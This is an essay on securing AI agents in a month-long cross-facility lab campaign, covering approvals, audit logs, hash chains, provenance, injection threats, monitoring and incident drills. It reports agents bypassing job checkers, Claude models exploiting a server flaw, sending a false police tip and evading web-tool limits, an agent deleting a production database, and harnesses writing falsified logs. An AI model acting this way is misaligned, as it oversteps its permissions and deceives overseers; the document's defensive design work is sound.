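In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose measurements in a self-driving laboratory, where software plans experiments and automated equipment carries them out. Researchers in Toronto prepared 28 small wells by hand, 24 containing reactions with different oxidants and amounts and four containing controls. The agent had to find which reaction made the most of an organic dye, using an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its components, partly by their mass.

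A researcher approves the campaign once. The approval card lists the objective, the measurement method, the volume and number of injections, and the wells the agent may use. She also has to switch on the agent's permission to act. Each request then goes through these checks:

1. Software on the agent's server compares it with the approved limits and checks that nobody has pressed the emergency stop.
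2. The laboratory's record service confirms that the sample exists and belongs to a project the researcher may use.
3. A service on the instrument's own computer takes a claim on the instrument. Only one session can hold the claim, so two users can't send commands at once.
4. The same service checks the method against its list of approved methods. Keeping to one method also makes the results comparable.
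5. The request joins a first-come, first-served queue with room for 20 runs.

The language model never sends a command to the instrument itself. If a check fails, it gets an error message that explains why.

During the campaign the agent made 465 tool calls, and the checks refused or deferred 12. Eight of these were repetitions, such as queuing a well twice. Two came while another session held the instrument, one when the queue was full, and one before the researcher had switched the agent on. The agent adjusted each time. It once worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results.

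That campaign measured every well, so it couldn't show whether the agent makes good choices when it has only a few injections. Liu and colleagues therefore ran 23 simulated campaigns in which the agent received the stored result for each well it picked. The agent found the best reaction in every campaign with at least eight injections, in two of three with four injections, and in none with one or two. It typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order.

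The size of the budget seems to have changed how the agent searched. In the one campaign with enough injections for all 28 wells, the agent worked through the plate in order and didn't reach the best well until its 21st injection. An approver who sets generous limits should therefore specify whether she wants a quick answer or full coverage.

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so somebody wrote the new limit directly into the record. In the end, the agent used 20 injections. The limit did not count 11 injections that the agent had made before the approval. A facility should count those too, and require the same approval for changing the limits as for setting them.

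This is good evidence that an agent can work within such checks for hours, but weaker evidence that the checks prevent danger. None of the 12 refusals prevented a hazardous experiment, because the checks cover whether a request is in order, not whether the chemistry is safe. The agent only measured samples, and nobody tested the emergency stop. The check on the number of injections runs on the agent's server. Facility A should run it on its own equipment, where a break-in at the university couldn't switch it off.

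Program checks have two common weaknesses: they can reject legitimate requests, and agents can bypass them. *ASCEND* illustrates both. Its checker for supercomputer jobs rejected 29 of 30 deliberately bad requests and held the last for a person, because it was for 10 node-hours and the limit for automatic approval was 8. But the checker also denied 3 of 14 legitimate requests, because it searches for forbidden words and those three files contained warnings against the forbidden actions. In all four of the paper's scientific examples, the agent bypassed the checker by using the ordinary submission command. At C, the check should be in the scheduler, so that every job has to pass it.

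### Asking someone who is away

In an ordinary OAuth grant, the scientist sits at a browser. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, define a way to ask her when she doesn't. South recommends it for agents. At C it would work like this:

1. The agent's software sends C's authorisation server a request that identifies the scientist and says what it wants to do.
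2. The server replies at once with a reference number, as Apereo's *OpenID Connect*, a guide to one such server, describes.
3. The server sends a prompt to the scientist's phone.
4. She logs in there and approves or refuses.
5. The software learns the result in one of three ways. It can keep asking the server (poll), the server can tell it that an answer is ready (ping), or the server can send the full result (push).

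The prompt can include a message about the request. A hijacked agent that writes this message could describe a large job as a small one, so C should generate the message from the job itself. The token the agent receives should cover only that job.

The agent can do other work while it waits for approval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the exact request and runs the saved version after approval, so the details can't change. *Right to History* (2026) describes a system that repeats the checks on an approved request before running it. C should do both, because a saved job may match exactly what the scientist approved but still exceed the remaining budget.

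*Right to History* also covers requests nobody answers. Its system can set a time limit and treat silence after that as a refusal. The agent loses a fifth of the budget it had reserved for the action with every refusal, which should discourage careless requests.

Treating silence as a refusal is only safe if doing nothing is safe. If A's furnace is overheating, its controller has to lower the temperature without waiting for anyone's approval.

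### Starting before the answer arrives

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting an agent begin work tentatively before a person approves it, then rolling the work back if the person refuses. This would help in long campaigns, where waiting for every answer is impractically slow. The paper proposes this as an engineering project, and engineers would still need to design ways to decide which actions are reversible, limit the burden of rolling back, and show a reviewer a whole chain of actions.

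*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would allow a rollback when a request goes unanswered, with compensating actions for effects that have already happened. It describes rollback as the control that requires the most from the underlying software. Few existing systems could support it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works included any kind of rollback, and even fewer could undo an effect outside the agent's own system.

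*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a more cautious computer security agent, which may cut off a suspicious login session by itself but needs a person's approval to wipe data. The agent must attach a reversal script to each action it proposes, and the system first tries the action on a simulated copy of the network.

C can delete a computing job's output, but it can't recover the node-hours the job used, which are what C most wants to protect. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which classifies actions by whether software can reverse them, similarly leaves out time already used because nobody can recover it. C could still start large jobs provisionally if it allowed only two at a time, which would put at most 200 node-hours at risk, or 1% of the campaign's budget.

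C should also hide the output until the scientist approves. Otherwise the campaign agent could use it to choose a new sample, and A might make that sample before the scientist refuses. A shouldn't start any synthesis while approval is pending.

### Tired approvers and the wrong approvers

In separate papers, South and Gekker and their colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which people who get too many requests start approving them without reading. This is plausible, but neither paper measures it or shows how many requests a person can judge well in a day. A facility could test this by mixing in a few fake requests that the approver should refuse.

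There is better evidence that software can ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, highlights RTBAS, a system that adjusts its requests to the estimated risk. In tests, RTBAS stopped every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%. However, this doesn't show that people read the remaining requests more carefully.

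An attentive approver may still lack the expertise to judge a request. The scientist can judge whether a simulation is worth 90 node-hours, but probably not whether a recipe will crack A's furnace. Even within chemistry, the most obvious measure can be misleading. In the Toronto experiment, some oxidants used up nearly all the starting material but made little dye, so someone who checked only how much had reacted would have picked the wrong ones. Liu and colleagues had three organic chemists review the agent's identification of the dye.

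Gekker and colleagues recommend giving reviewers a short summary with supporting details and a way to check it against the raw data. They advise against using a second agent as the reviewer. Agents trained on similar data tend to share blind spots, and the same malicious text may fool both. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a chemical-safety agent that assesses hazards before a person approves the limits. The two recommendations are compatible if the safety agent can only raise objections and A's chemist still makes the decision.

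### Two requests in the invented campaign

At 1:30 a.m. on day 26, C's sub-agent requests a job of 90 node-hours. C sends a prompt to the scientist's phone and starts the job provisionally, while the sub-agent continues with smaller jobs. The scientist reads C's description at 7:40 and refuses the job because it nearly repeats a simulation from day 22. By then the job has finished and used 84 node-hours. C deletes the output, which the campaign agent never saw, but can't recover the node-hours.

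On the evening of day 27, a Saturday, A's sub-agent requests a synthesis at 850 °C. A's chemist doesn't answer, so after two hours A's software asks her deputy, who doesn't answer either. The request expires after 12 hours and A returns the synthesis to the budget. The robot runs cooler recipes overnight, and the sub-agent can ask again on Monday.

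## Record who did what, for whom and under which grant

On Monday morning A's chemist finds an expired request for a synthesis at 850 °C. Before she decides whether the agent may ask again, she wants to know which agent sent the request, for whom, and why it chose that temperature. A's log can contain the first two answers. The third depends on records at the university, so she needs to be able to match the two sets of records.

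### What one record contains

WISE's *SCI v2 How-to*, guidance for research infrastructures that work together, describes traceability as who, what, where, when and how. Agents need a longer list. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published a draft with seven minimum entries. Under IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), an audit log must record:

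- the agent
- the user or system it acts for
- the tool or resource
- the requested action and the decision on it
- the time, with an identifier that links related requests
- any security check or risk rating that influenced the decision
- any later revocation and its cause

An IETF working group has since adopted a later version, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), but it is still a draft.

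Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the list requires recording the action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. This matters at a laboratory, where a log could meet the minimum by recording that an agent started a synthesis, even if it omitted the temperature. The log of a month-long campaign also needs to include the model version and one campaign identifier that all the facilities use.

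Here is A's record of one synthesis, with invented entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Campaign | CAMP-52, the same at A, B, C and the university |
| Request | A-7731, following instruction U-20418 |
| Agent | Agent-0418, A's sub-agent |
| Responsible person | Person-3302, the scientist's number at the university |
| Delegation chain | Person-3302 → Agent-0417 → Agent-0418 |
| Grant | Hash of the macaroon with day 22's restrictions |
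| Policy decision | Allowed under version 4 of A's rules; no approval needed up to 800 °C |
| Action | Start a synthesis: recipe 5, 640 °C, 1.5 g |
| Resource | A's furnace; the product is sample A-0286 |
| Model and software | Exact model version, hash of the container image, version of the agent's identity record |
| Time | Day 22, 09:12:04 UTC |

A stores a hash of the macaroon because anyone who read a full credential in the log might be able to use it. The IETF draft gives the same advice about tokens.

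A writes the record when it makes the decision and later adds the outcome in a second entry with the same request number. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites guidance against reconstructing records after a workflow has finished. A also records refusals, since a series of them may be the first sign of a hijacked agent.

Some entries are more reliable than others. A can observe the action, the furnace and the time directly, but it has to rely on the university for the model version. An approval should come from the server that issued it. Zhao gives an invented example of an agent that emails a document to a press address and logs a confirmation under the user's name. The authorisation server holds no matching grant, so the confirmation shows only that someone or something confirmed the email in the agent's interface.

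### From a faulty sample back to an instruction

On day 24, B's sub-agent measures sample A-0286 and finds mostly unreacted starting material. The university's investigator works backwards:

1. B's record of the exposure contains the sample's label, which leads to A's record above.
2. A's furnace log confirms that the sample reached 640 °C, as requested. The furnace hadn't drifted this time.
3. A's record refers to instruction U-20418, which the campaign agent sent that morning. It also asked for 640 °C, so the sub-agent passed it on correctly.
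4. The university kept the text that the campaign agent's model received and the text it produced. A simulation at C had recommended 740 °C, and the model wrote 640.

The investigator then searches forwards and finds that the same instruction produced two more samples, which B can skip.

Nobody exceeded their permissions here. An access log records requests and decisions, so it helps staff judge whether A should have allowed the synthesis. Scientific provenance is the history of a result: the samples, data, settings and programs that went into it. A refused request produces nothing, so it belongs in the access log but not in a sample's provenance. The wrong temperature looks like any other permitted value in the access log, and only the provenance connects it to the simulation.

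PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, describes provenance as a graph of entities (data or objects), activities, and agents (people or software responsible for an activity). Relations such as "used" and "wasGeneratedBy" connect them. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to AI agents. It represents each tool call as an activity linked to the model calls that led to it. Each model call is linked to its prompt, its response, and the model's name, provider and settings. The same graph includes ordinary computing tasks and sensor data.

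The demonstration used a workflow that imitates metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge, where an agent makes a decision for each layer and each decision feeds into the next. A user who finds a bad decision on layer 2 can retrieve the prompt and response, trace the inputs back to the sensor data, and list the later layers the decision affected. Developers add a one-line marker to each tool and send model calls through a wrapper that records them.

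This is an early demonstration, again at a single laboratory and without live data from the printer. The evaluation consists of example queries. The first implementation recorded only the agent's ID and name, although the model can include more information.

The classes that Souza and colleagues describe don't include grants or policy decisions. A facility can link each activity to its grant and policy decision by storing the request number with the activity. PROV's "actedOnBehalfOf" relation can represent the delegation chain from the sub-agent to the campaign agent to the scientist. If somebody later discovers that a grant was stolen, one query of these records can find every sample and dataset that depended on it.

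Getting three facilities to record all this the same way is difficult. *ProvCards* (2026) notes that workflow engines, scripts, databases and outside services often have incompatible provenance systems, and that recording more detail adds overhead. The facilities can start by sharing identifiers for the campaign, the request and the sample, and leave the rest in each facility's own format.

The graph also records less about why an agent made a choice. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), PROV covers how agents use and produce data, but has no direct way to record that evidence supports or contradicts a claim. A PROV graph would link the simulation to the instruction without flagging that 740 had become 640. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) recommends also recording the exact input, the model's confidence and the decision rule. In practice, reasons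 are often lost. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) describes a seven-month audit of a notebook that people and agents shared. The reason for accepting one curve fit over the others remained only in the free text of one agent's study. Even a complete transcript contains only the reason the model gave, which may not be what determined its choice.

### What PegasusAI Studio keeps, and what needs consent

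The investigator could trace the mistake to the model only because the university had kept the model's input and output. On PegasusAI Studio, keeping those records would depend on the user.

Studio always records each user's usage: the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), how long tool calls took, which model and provider were used, and how often requests were retried. It also keeps records of failed workflows. It records the text of prompts and responses and the arguments of tool calls, including shell commands, only with the user's consent.

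In Thareja and colleagues' system, a guided tour asks users for consent with no answer selected in advance, and users can change their answer later. If the software can't read the setting, it assumes the user refused. The central collector also strips the text from any record that lacks a consent marker, in case a running container still has an old setting.

After a refusal, staff may see that a tool call took four seconds without knowing which command it ran. The workflow system and the scheduler still record submitted jobs, but under the user's name. For sample A-0286, an investigator might find the wrong temperature in the workflow's files and never learn that the model had received the right one.

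Recording everything also creates risks. Prompts can contain unpublished ideas, colleagues' names or a password that someone pasted by mistake, so the store of transcripts becomes a target for thieves. Scientists who dislike being recorded may move their work to an agent the facility can't see, which would leave staff with even less information.

A reasonable compromise is to require, as a condition of access, that every command an unattended agent sends to shared equipment be logged with its arguments. The campaign agent's prompts can stay encrypted at the university, which opens them only for an investigation. Studio's stricter rule suits its present use better, because a person approves every workflow before it runs.

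### Reading logs that belong to three institutions

Comparing event times in logs from different sites depends on synchronised clocks. *General Log Retention Policies*, written for a digital wallet system, requires every logging system to synchronise with a reliable time source, but small errors remain. If A's and C's clocks can each be wrong by two seconds, their timestamps can't establish the order of two events less than four seconds apart. References between records are more dependable. A's record names instruction U-20418, so the instruction came first even if the timestamps put it later.

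The facilities also have to agree on how long to keep their logs. Under CERN's *Grid Log Retention Guidelines*, computing sites should keep job details and raw logs for at least 90 days. A site that deleted them as soon as that period ended would lose the campaign's first entries about two months after day 30, possibly before anyone had written a paper about the material. Raw logs take up a lot of space, but the audit records are short enough for the facilities to keep for as long as the scientific data.

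Some records reveal confidential research. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) suggests logging hashes of sensitive inputs instead of the inputs themselves, but this works poorly for values that are easy to guess. A's 8 recipes and 701 whole-degree temperatures between 200 and 900 °C make 5,608 combinations. A computer can hash all of them in well under a second and look for a match. A should therefore use a keyed hash (an HMAC, as in macaroons) and keep the key to itself.

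Logs of what agents do often contain information about people. EGI, a European federation of computing centres, counts credential identifiers and records of usage, accounting and security as personal data. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) notes that delegation chains can reveal who works with whom and how an organisation is structured. The campaign's shared records therefore identify the scientist by a number that only the university can match to her name. This reduces what a leak would expose, but the records are probably still personal data because the university can make that match.

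Some federations already have rules about who may read shared logs. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada classifies most logs as high-risk information. By default, it lets members of its federation share them under the label TLP:AMBER, which restricts how far recipients may pass them on. After a security incident, AARC's *Security Incident Response Procedure* calls for a report to all Sirtfi members in the affected federations within a month, under the same label or a stricter one. AARC (2026) has revised its policy templates, and the university could adapt them instead of writing its own.

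Each facility keeps its own full log of the campaign. Staff at the other two can search by campaign identifier and see the request number, agent, decision and time. To see arguments such as the temperature, they have to give a reason, and the facility records that they did so and looked. The scientist can read everything about her own campaign except other people's personal data.

### What a hash chain can prove

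A facility that relies on another's log needs to know whether anyone has altered it. A common protection is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash depends on the one before. *aiAuthZ* (2026) calculates it like this:

*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ rᵢ)*

Here *rᵢ* is the content of entry *i*, *H* is a hash function, and ‖ means joining the pieces together. Suppose a log has 1,000 entries and somebody changes the fiftieth. Its hash no longer matches, and to correct it they would have to recalculate that hash and the 950 after it.

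That is quick work for a program, so a plain chain doesn't stop an administrator who can rewrite the whole log. A secret key *K* makes it harder:

*hᵢ = HMAC(K, i ‖ rᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)*

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a chain like this against five types of tampering, including deleted and reordered entries, and the chain detected all 500 attempts. The simulated attackers didn't have the key, and an operator who has it can still rewrite the log.

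Deleting entries from the end of the log is even easier. As *BioFirewall* (2026) explains, the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a log that has lost its last hundred entries looks like a complete but shorter one. Giving the latest hash and the number of entries to somebody else remedies both problems. If A, B and C exchange theirs every hour, none of them can secretly change anything more than an hour old. A trusted timestamping service, which *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes, could do the same job.

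A facility can still delete personal data from a chained log. aiAuthZ erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes, and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain can still be verified, and the outcome of each decision remains on record.

However, a hash chain protects only the entries it contains. *Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks log protection in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. An entry can be false at any of these levels. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) says that its system doesn't guarantee that every event reaches the log.

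In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain would expose false logs written by a harness, the program that runs a model as an agent and usually writes its log. They added a chain to one harness and made the harness write false logs in 28 runs, leaving out the model's reply in 14 and inventing a sentence in the other 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

The problem also occurs without deliberate falsification. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, saved logs that lacked some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model. When the harness rejected a reply, it recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Reading the logs more carefully doesn't help much. When each log contained one careful alteration, the best AI reader spotted about half of the alterations, and groups of three people spotted 37%.

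### How a review finds what is missing

A second log written by a different system works far better. Dai and colleagues recorded the traffic between harness and model, along with every program that ran, in a ledger the harness couldn't change. They then checked the ledger and the harness's log against each other to find what the harness's log had omitted, invented or altered. In 84 runs with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms. These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so a 30-day campaign will produce messier logs. But a facility already has a second log in its queue or scheduler, which records every request that passes through it.

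Zhao recommends deciding exactly what to check before opening any records. For the campaign, the university's reviewer writes down the claim that every job the campaign ran at C from day 1 to day 30 had a valid grant when it started. She lists three logs with separate writers: the agent's log at the university, the grants in C's authorisation server, and the jobs in C's scheduler. She also defines the possible results in advance. One job without a grant contradicts the claim, provided the authorisation server's log is complete. The claim is supported only if the scheduler's log covers every job and each job has a grant. Otherwise, it is undecidable.

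The agent's log contains 1,431 submissions and the scheduler's contains 1,434 jobs. A reviewer who compared only the totals would look for three missing entries. Matching the request numbers reveals seven differences, because 1,429 entries appear in both logs:

| Where the entry appears | Number | Explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's log only | 2 | The connection failed before the request reached the queue | No job ran |
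| Scheduler only | 3 | C restarted the jobs after hardware faults and checked the grant again | Valid grant |
| Scheduler only | 1 | The university's machine crashed before writing the entry | Valid grant; the agent's log was incomplete |
| Scheduler only | 1 | The job started during the server fault on day 22, and the server's log for those 40 minutes is lost | Undecidable |

The last job is suspicious, because C should have refused everything while its server couldn't load the grant. But the lost log might have contained a grant, so the reviewer can't call the job a violation. Because of that one job, she can't tell whether the whole claim is true. She reports the lost log as a separate fault, and C starts sending copies of its server's log to another machine. GÉANT, which runs Europe's research network, recommends a central logging service for all systems, mainly so that intruders can't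 destroy the evidence.

This comparison would miss an action that bypassed both writers. For example, a program run on one of C's login nodes never passes through the scheduler, so the reviewer also checks how much processor time the campaign's account used there. At A, she can count containers. If the robot's log shows 388 syntheses but 389 containers are gone from the shelf, somebody needs to look for the extra one.

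## Test the design and prepare for a hijacked agent

Counting containers at the end of the campaign can reveal an extra synthesis, but by then the material is gone. Deliberately causing failures before day 1 is a less wasteful way to look for gaps. Failures are hardest to notice when every credential is valid.

### Why a hijacked agent passes every identity check

A credential shows which agent sent a request, but not why. A language model receives its instructions and its data as text and can't reliably tell them apart, so text planted in the data (a prompt injection) can change what the agent does. If an injection took over C's sub-agent, C would still recognise the agent, the scientist's grant would still cover the job, and the log would correctly name both the agent and the scientist.

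Li and colleagues describe four routes for such attacks on a supercomputer. An attacker can plant text in shared project files, or in temporary storage that different users' jobs share on one node. A compromised tool can return instructions along with its results. Several hijacked agents can also split a theft between them. It is hard to detect stolen data leaving the centre because an agent has to send text to its model, usually over an encrypted connection that the centre allows.

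The campaign's limits reduce the damage even if nobody detects the attack, but a hijacked sub-agent could still spend C's whole daily cap on pointless simulations.

### Agents that exceed their task with no attacker

An agent can also exceed its task when nobody has tampered with its input. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases on real websites in which Anthropic's Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in their own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

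In one case, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the university's server, and used the flaw to run commands there and finish the calculation. This could easily have happened at a research facility.

In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on random web pages and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, which the police system marked as spam. The model's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. A list of prohibitions will probably always have gaps like this, which is a good reason for the campaign's permission table to list what the agent may do. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, so a facility can't count on the agent's operator to notice a problem quickly.

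These cases show that such behaviour happens, but not how often it would happen in a research campaign. Much of it came from evaluations, which can put models in unusual situations, but ordinary work can go wrong too. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that in May an agent at PocketOS, a software company, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent could run deletion commands without anyone's confirmation. Over 30 days the campaign agent will encounter many expired or mismatched credentials, so testers should watch closely what it does after a login fails.

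US agencies now treat the two kinds of failure separately. In October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents with highly capable agents, mainly during training and evaluation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that their term "control incident" covers only significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed, which excludes prompt injection. The distinction matters more for deciding where to look next than for stopping the agent. After an injection, investigators should check every agent that read the same text. If nobody planted instructions, they should check other agents that use the same model.

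### Watching what the agent does

Since identity checks can't reveal a hijacking, Li and colleagues built AEGIS, a system that compares an agent's behaviour with limits declared for its job:

1. Before the job starts, somebody declares which folders it may open, which network addresses it may contact, which programs it may run and how much data it may send. AEGIS ties these limits to the job's number.
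2. Software on each node records the files the agent opens, the connections it makes and the programs it starts.
3. Every second, the node sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which compares it with the limits. The verifier also looks for suspicious patterns across agents, such as one agent writing a file that another soon reads.
4. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the job, removes its access to shared files, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

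AEGIS detected all four types of attack in all three trials of each, in about half a second. The delay came mostly from the one-second reporting interval, because the attacks began about halfway through it. With reports every ten seconds, detection took five seconds. Before detection, the attacks typically sent out 50 to 519 bytes, which is enough to leak a password but very little of a dataset.

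AEGIS also raised no alert on 42 benign actions, but this is a small sample, and the actions ran in a controlled test program, not on the live system. If AEGIS wrongly flagged 7% of benign actions, it would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none of the 42. At one action per job, that rate would produce about 100 false alarms over the campaign's 1,500 jobs.

The live tests used a single machine, and Li and colleagues designed both the attacks and the defence. The results show that the mechanism works, but not that it would stop an attacker who knew the limits and stayed within them. Li and colleagues also don't consider their central verifier ready for systems with thousands of nodes.

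AEGIS depends heavily on well-written limits. In the controlled test, it caught none of the four attacks when the only limits were on file locations. Li and colleagues provide templates and can have a language model draft limits from a task description, but they want people to review them wherever security matters most. For the campaign, C could start from its row in the permission table and add the network addresses each job needs.

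AEGIS would monitor only C's own nodes. If the sub-agent runs in the university's cloud account, C would see the sub-agent's jobs but not the sub-agent itself, so the university would need its own monitoring. AEGIS also would not detect a senseless recipe at A, where the caps and temperature ranges have to limit the damage.

A decoy takes less work to add. The October practices recommend placing such "canaries" where an agent has no reason to go. C could create a folder that looks like another project's data and raise an alarm if any of the campaign's jobs opens it.

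### An acceptance checklist from NIST's tenets

NIST has a separate project on agent identity. In its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked how organisations should identify agents and which standards they could adapt. After more than 600 responses, Booth and three colleagues published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

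Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST holds that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. The project will end with a practical guide based on laboratory demonstrations. The guide may fit a research campaign only partly, because the university and the three facilities each control only part of the campaign. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the original proposal focused on businesses that can see and control the agents in their own systems.

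The tenets are still a useful basis for deciding whether the campaign is ready to start. The rows in the checklist below may not match NIST's ten tenets exactly, because I divided them from Biometric Update's summary, which describes the tenets together without numbering them. The pass conditions are invented for the campaign.

| Principle | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| The agent has its own identity | Staff at each facility can tell the agent's request from the scientist's in their own logs, and can suspend the agent while she stays logged in |
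| Someone is accountable for it | Given one log entry, staff can name and reach the scientist or her deputy within 15 minutes |
| Delegation stays within every grant | C refuses a request that the scientist and the sub-agent may make but the campaign agent may not |
| Access is minimal | For every limit in the permission table, a request just inside it succeeds and one just outside it fails |
| Access is temporary | A copied one-hour token fails after an hour, and a job still in the queue when day 30 ends never starts |
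| Access is revocable | B and C refuse new requests within six minutes of the university's notice, and A's staff can stop the sub-agent from their own controls |
| People decide when the stakes are high | A synthesis at 850 °C doesn't start without the chemist's approval, even if the agent reports that she gave it |
| Permissions are separate from the agent's choices | When testers tell the agent to ignore its limits, the facility still refuses, and the agent's account can't edit the rules |
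| Access decisions are deterministic | The same request, sent 20 times under the same conditions with different explanations, gets the same answer every time |
| The log reveals tampering | The agent's account can't change the log, and a copy with its last ten entries missing fails the comparison with the hash that another facility holds |

The six minutes at B and C allow five for collecting the notice and one for a cached answer to expire.

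Passing the test in one row doesn't make up for failing another. Biometric Update gives the confused deputy attack as an example, because preventing it requires delegation, least privilege, deterministic decisions and a separate policy together. The facility that would bear the damage should decide whether a failure blocks the launch. C might accept a slow answer from the scientist's deputy for a week, but B shouldn't give the agent access to the detector until revocation works.

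*Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents* raises the question of whether anyone will know when a tool's model changes. The university can also test this before launch by switching the agent to a model that its record doesn't list. The test passes if the agent's access stops until the facilities have accepted the change.

### Four drills before day 1

The checklist mostly tests one control at a time, while drills test whether staff and software can handle a failure together. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* recommends that partners agree beforehand on what counts as success, because one team may be satisfied with an alert while another expects containment.

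The drills must also be safe. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the October practices advise using AI to attack controls only where its out-of-scope actions couldn't harm critical systems. In the campaign's rehearsal, A therefore uses empty containers and a cold furnace, B keeps the X-ray shutter closed, and C provides a test project with 10 node-hours.

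Testers make out-of-scope requests in two ways. First, they use a script that holds the agent's credential to send forbidden requests, such as a job for another project. This tests the facility's limits independently of the model's choices. Then they put a harmless instruction in a test file, ask the agent to analyse the file, and record whether it obeys the instruction. They also watch what the agent does after a refusal. It passes if it reports the problem and stops, and fails if it looks for another way to get access.

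Testers should also try something the rules allow but nobody wants, such as running ten identical simulations in a row. C will accept them all, so the drill measures how long a person takes to notice.

**Revoke access during a job.** C starts one job, leaves a second in the queue and sets a third to restart automatically. The university then withdraws the grant. Testers time how long each service keeps accepting requests and check the next morning that nothing has restarted. At A, they repeat the drill for each stage of a recipe's stopping sequence.

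In the **disconnection test**, A's staff unplug its outside connection for two hours, and the university revokes the sub-agent's access during that time. A passes if the sub-agent loses access when its last cached check expires and the controller can still bring the furnace to a safe state. After A reconnects, instructions queued outside during the outage must not run when they arrive. Testers also check that B and C detect that A is offline and don't treat the lack of messages from it as a sign that all is well.

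**Reconstructing an action from the logs.** Somebody outside the project picks one test sample. A reviewer has an hour to identify the agent, the person responsible, the grant and the instruction behind it. She starts with only the facility's log, in case the university's records are unavailable or false. Asking the agent to repeat its decision doesn't count as evidence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May warned that AI systems can respond differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce.

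Each failure needs a named person to fix it and a date for repeating the drill. The university should also repeat the parts of the drill that depend on the model's behaviour after every model change, including the one on day 17.

### One incident across three facilities

The last drill involves everyone. In the invented example, it takes place on a Friday evening two weeks before day 1, and the testers make one of the campaign's jobs open C's decoy folder.

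| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 6:40 p.m. | C's software suspends the job and C's sub-agent |
| 6:52 p.m. | C's operator confirms the alarm and phones the university, but the office closed at five |
| 8:15 p.m. | She reaches the scientist, who has no authority to suspend the agent's record |
| 8:31 p.m. | The scientist finds a colleague in the university's identity team, who suspends the campaign agent and all three sub-agents |
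| 8:36 p.m. | B and C have both received the notice |
| 8:40 p.m. | A's manager answers her phone and stops the last sub-agent |

C's first response is fast because it is automatic. Participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. But stopping the whole campaign takes two hours, and in that time a hijacked sub-agent at A could use up its 20 syntheses for the day.

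The delay comes from people who don't know whom to call or who lack the authority to act. The university therefore sets up a duty phone for nights and weekends and lets the duty officer suspend the campaign without asking the scientist. Restoring it still requires both the scientist and the identity team. This makes it easy to stop the agent by mistake, but an unnecessary stop usually wastes a few hours of work, while a wrong restart could destroy B's detector. In a second rehearsal, everything stops in 14 minutes.

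The team also counts what it stopped unnecessarily. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that responders who can't see how far an incident reaches may suspend far more than they need to. The scientist's three other projects should keep running throughout this rehearsal.

The university should stop a hijacked agent without destroying the evidence. Deleting the agent's container might erase the only copy of that day's memory, so the university should freeze the container and keep the logs and refused requests. It should also replace every credential the agent could reach, because a compromised agent can act through other connected services even after one machine is isolated.

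The investigators then look for the cause by listing what the agent read before it first misbehaved and asking each facility which other agents read the same files. If they find planted text, C warns the file's owner, because the attacker used the owner's system even if that system wasn't the target. The October practices recommend notifying such third parties and sharing timelines with their responders, as well as having people verify the key facts and using models from a different family to cross-check them.

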